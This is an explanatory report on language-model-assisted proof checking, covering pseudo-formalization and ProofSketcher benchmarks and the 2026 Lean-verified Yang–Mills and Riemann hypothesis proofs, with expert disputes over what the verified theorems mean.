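Some researchers have tried to keep part of the structure of a formal proof without the full effort of formalizing it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to divide a written proof into modules. Each module states its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language, and a graph records how the modules depend on each other. The graph may not contain loops, since a loop would make the proof circular.

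The same model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules on which that module depends are correct. It must also check that the premises of those modules hold wherever the argument uses them. Another step decides which reported errors matter. Language models therefore make every judgement, including whether the modules match the original proof.

One olympiad solution shows early on that a set cannot contain both d and −d, and later wrongly concludes from this that all non-zero members of the set have the same sign. The set could contain 1 and −2, for example. The two claims are far apart in the original text, but the module for the later argument places them side by side, and the checker found the error.

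On Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad-style solutions with labelled steps, the method found about as many errors as a model that read the whole solution, roughly 90% after eight runs. It also raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. A harder test used 16 proofs of research problems, in which referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run, the method found 66% of them, compared with 54% for ordinary grading by the same model, GPT-5.5, a difference of about three errors. For both methods, about three-quarters of the reported errors were real.

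The method still gives no guarantee. On 100 research papers with mistakes that their authors later corrected, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs. The method outperformed ordinary grading on Hard2Verify even when either the check for faithful translation or the separate checking of modules was removed, so part of the benefit probably comes from writing out the premises. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training policies to write in this format directly, which would avoid the translation step, but they have not tested this.

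### Proof sketches

*ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) requires a theorem already written in a formal language. A language model writes a sketch in which each step has a formal goal and a method, such as induction or splitting into cases. A small kernel turns the sketch into exact claims that need proof. For a split on a condition c, for example, it creates one claim that assumes c and another that assumes its negation.

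The kernel proves simple claims itself and sends others to external solvers. A solver must return a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a trusted program can check. If a claim fails, the language model revises only that part of the sketch. The model writes the sketch but does not judge whether the proof passes.

Kommuru and colleagues report that ProofSketcher solved 92.2% of miniF2F and 44.6% of ProofNet, compared with 88.9% and 37.1% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They do not name the language model that wrote the sketches, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the method. They also warn that an error in translating a claim for an external solver could make the system accept something false. ProofSketcher's scores are not comparable with those for pseudo-formalisation, because it makes formal proofs easier to write, whereas pseudo-formalisation makes written proofs easier to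 grade.

### Yang–Mills

In autumn 2026, formal verification became the main evidence for proofs that nobody could read in full. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. The result is related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, which also asks for a proof that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's proof does not address the mass gap.

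OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to a report in Mint, they checked that the formalisation, about a million lines of Lean, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Lean had confirmed that the formal theorem follows from its axioms, and the physicists assessed what that theorem means.

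That meaning is disputed. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that OpenAI proved only weak existence. Such a proof shows that a series of approximations has a limit but may show little about the limit's properties. The official problem statement excludes weak existence unless other methods establish properties such as the mass gap. Edward Witten, who helped write that statement, nevertheless called the proof a "very important milestone".

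The committee later released the written proof. In his next post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit says that the committee's assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims, and that the assessments of OpenAI's related results are highly incomplete. Running the Lean kernel again cannot settle his objection, because it concerns whether the verified theorem is the one required by the prize problem.

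### The Riemann hypothesis

The statement was less of a problem for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal version in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and he published no readable version.

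The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof. Two comparison tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's version. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

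Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a separate record of his checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), all 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Those theorems include a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not the broadest generalisations. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives his checking times as about 28 minutes with one checker and just over 3 minutes with con-leche.

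Experts have confirmed what the theorem states and how the checks were run, but they have not yet followed the argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge acknowledged he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quoted the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human fully understood the proof. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.
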